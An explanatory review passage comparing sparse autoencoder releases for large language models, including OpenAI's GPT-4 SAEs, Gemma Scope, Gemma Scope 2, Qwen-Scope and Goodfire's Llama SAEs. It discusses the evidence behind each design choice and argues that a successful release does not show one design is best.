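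This comparison matches the SAEs on squared error as well as L0, unlike the usual comparison of frontiers. If a ReLU SAE needed four times as many latents as a TopK SAE to reach the same error, the two would still count as equal on reconstruction, and the comparison would measure only how much harm the remaining error does. The result supports TopK, but it doesn't show how much better TopK reconstructs GPT-4's activations at a given dictionary size.

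The SAE for GPT-4 was also only a partial success. Gao and colleagues looked at random tokens on which a latent fired and found that many didn't fit a single concept, especially on GPT-4.

### Gemma Scope

Two months later, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a set of JumpReLU SAEs trained on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on three layers of Gemma 2 27B. The team chose JumpReLU because it was a "slight Pareto improvement" over other designs and because it lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

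The evidence came from the team's own JumpReLU paper, in which it had tested the design on Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. Gemma 2 9B was also one of the models where the team planned to use the design. The 27B model was three times larger, but the team used only dictionaries of 131,000 latents on it, no wider than those in the paper.

Human raters found latents from JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs about equally interpretable at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. A second test, which used a language model's descriptions of the latents to predict how strongly each would fire, also showed little difference, so interpretability was not a reason to prefer JumpReLU.

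Most of the changes for scale involved data handling. Activations can differ in size by several orders of magnitude between layers, so the team rescaled them, as in the JumpReLU paper, and could then use one learning rate in every run. Storing the activations from 8 billion tokens at a single site in the 9B model took about 100 tebibytes, but it was at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them.

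### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a second collection, this time for its Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's blog post *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters. Every layer of every model has SAEs of two widths, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. Four layers of each model also have SAEs of other widths, up to 1 million latents.

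McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* with JumpReLU and a version of the Matryoshka loss. They used one penalty to push L0 toward a chosen target and another to discourage latents that fire too often, which are a known weakness of JumpReLU. An aggressive version of the second penalty eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

The technical paper gives a reconstruction result as its main reason for using JumpReLU, again calling JumpReLU a "slight Pareto improvement over other approaches". It also says that JumpReLU makes it easy to directly penalise latents that activate often. It cites no results on disentanglement (the separation of one concept from another), and its references include neither SAEBench nor a paper on Matryoshka SAEs.

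In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a shorter post, the team explained that it used the Matryoshka loss because others had documented its benefits for feature absorption. In its blog post, Google DeepMind went further and credited the loss with helping SAEs find more useful concepts and fixing certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. McDougall and colleagues are more cautious, listing whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting among the open problems for other researchers.

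Adding the Matryoshka loss is the clearest case of a team choosing a method for a large model despite its effect on reconstruction. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEBench ranked Matryoshka SAEs below ordinary JumpReLU SAEs on reconstruction at low L0. The Matryoshka loss may therefore have worsened reconstruction by more than JumpReLU had slightly improved it, which weakens the argument for JumpReLU.

The evidence on absorption doesn't cover this exact design either. SAEBench's Matryoshka SAEs used BatchTopK instead of JumpReLU and had no penalty on frequent latents, and the largest language model in that comparison was Gemma-2-2B. Ghosh and colleagues later found that Matryoshka SAEs also had the least absorption on Qwen3-8B, which makes the choice look more reasonable, but that model is less than a third of the size of Gemma 3 27B.

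McDougall and colleagues didn't publish a comparison with SAEs trained without the Matryoshka loss. They found that latents early in the dictionary tended to fire more often on Gemma 3 1B. The Matryoshka loss should produce this pattern, but a latent can fire often and still miss the words that more specific latents have absorbed. The paper's charts of reconstruction and interpretability scores also cover only the 1B model.

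Hardware also influenced the choice of design. The team experimented with BatchTopK, whose fixed number of active latents per batch allows faster code on Google's TPU chips. It typically used BatchTopK to train SAEs that span several layers, then converted them to JumpReLU for release. For single-layer SAEs, it generally used JumpReLU throughout. The paper has no scores that compare the two designs. The team writes that it is "less excited" about research into new SAE designs.

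### Other open releases

The table lists releases for large language models with the source of the main evidence for each design.

| Language model | Published | Latents per SAE | Design | Main evidence for the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | May 2024 | 1 million to 34 million | ReLU | Success on a one-layer model |
| GPT-4 | June 2024 | 16 million | TopK | Comparison on GPT-2, with limited support from GPT-4 |
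| Gemma 2 27B | August 2024 | 131,000 | JumpReLU | Comparison on Gemma 2 9B |
| Gemma 3 27B | December 2025 | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU with Matryoshka loss | Comparisons on Gemma 2 9B (JumpReLU) and Gemma-2-2B (Matryoshka) |
| Qwen3-32B | May 2026 | 65,000 | BatchTopK | Comparisons on Gemma-2-2B |

The last row comes from the *Qwen3-32B* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the latents of published SAEs. Adam Karvonen, an author of SAEBench, trained these SAEs. SAEBench had already tested BatchTopK, which had the best reconstruction in that benchmark, and dictionaries of up to 65,000 latents, so the step to Qwen3-32B increased only the size of the language model. Neuronpedia also hosts BatchTopK SAEs that Andy Arditi trained for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model.

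Alibaba released SAEs for seven of its own models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The dictionaries have about 80,000 latents for Qwen3.5-27B and 32,000 or 128,000 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The second model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. It has 35 billion parameters, but its activations have only 2,048 entries, the same as Qwen3-1.7B's and fewer than half of Qwen3.5-27B's 5,120. A model with many parameters can therefore give an SAE a fairly small vector to reconstruct, which is another reason to be careful with claims about "larger models".

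The interpretability company Goodfire also released SAEs for two of Meta's models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Before release, Goodfire removed harmful and dead latents, which together made up about 30% of the dictionary for the 8B model but only 3.5% for the 70B model. So SAEs for larger language models don't necessarily have more dead latents.

Goodfire also reported that SAEs narrower and sparser than usual were better for steering, though probably worse for classification. Reconstruction improves with more latents and a higher L0, so a team that chose its settings by reconstruction alone would have picked wider, denser SAEs. This is one company's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it comes from work with a much larger model than the published steering studies used.

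### Why a successful release doesn't rank designs

A release can show that a design works on a large model, meaning that training succeeds, most latents are alive and many are interpretable. Showing that the design is the best choice requires comparing it with SAEs of other designs, trained on the same model with the same care. For example, a release with only JumpReLU SAEs for a 27-billion-parameter model can show that they work well, but not whether TopK SAEs would have worked better.

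Success is weak evidence that a design is the best one, partly because many designs work. Suppose one of four designs is best for a large model and a team picks one at random. If the best design has a 95% chance of working and each of the others has a 90% chance, a successful release raises the probability that the team picked the best one from 25% to 26%. Teams are also less likely to release SAEs that fail, so we would see mostly successes even if some designs often failed at scale.

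Comparing separate releases doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in too many other ways. For example, two collections cover the Qwen3 models. *Qwen-Scope* mostly uses base models and Alibaba's private training data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions, trained on a public dataset. If one collection scored higher, the cause might be the model versions or the training data rather than the SAE design.

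Even reconstruction error is hard to compare across releases, because teams prepare their activations differently. For example, Delisle and Tan point out that *Qwen-Scope* leaves out unusually large activations without giving the exact cut-off, so outsiders can't fully reproduce its conditions.

A direct comparison on a large model would take a lot of compute, but much less than a full release. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 to produce Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs. A comparison could use one layer, and all the designs could share the same stored activations. Their code processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for a dictionary of 131,000 latents, using eight TPU chips. At that speed, training an SAE on 8 billion activations takes about 24 hours. Testing several sparsity levels and seeds per design would multiply this,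 as would using a larger language model, but a company that can train a full collection probably has enough compute for the comparison.

### The largest models with a comparison

GPT-4 appears to be the largest language model with a published comparison of several designs. Gao's group measured the damage to predictions at a fixed L0 and squared error. The largest open model with such a comparison appears to be Gemma 2 9B, on which the JumpReLU paper compared three designs for reconstruction and interpretability, and Wang and colleagues compared five for steering. The largest model on which designs have been compared for absorption appears to be Qwen3-8B, where Ghosh and colleagues tested four.

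Llama 3.3 70B is almost eight times the size of Gemma 2 9B, so anyone choosing a design for a model that large has to extrapolate from these comparisons on smaller models. They are a poor guide for steering, because when Wang's group selected the latents that steered best, the ranking of designs differed even between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.
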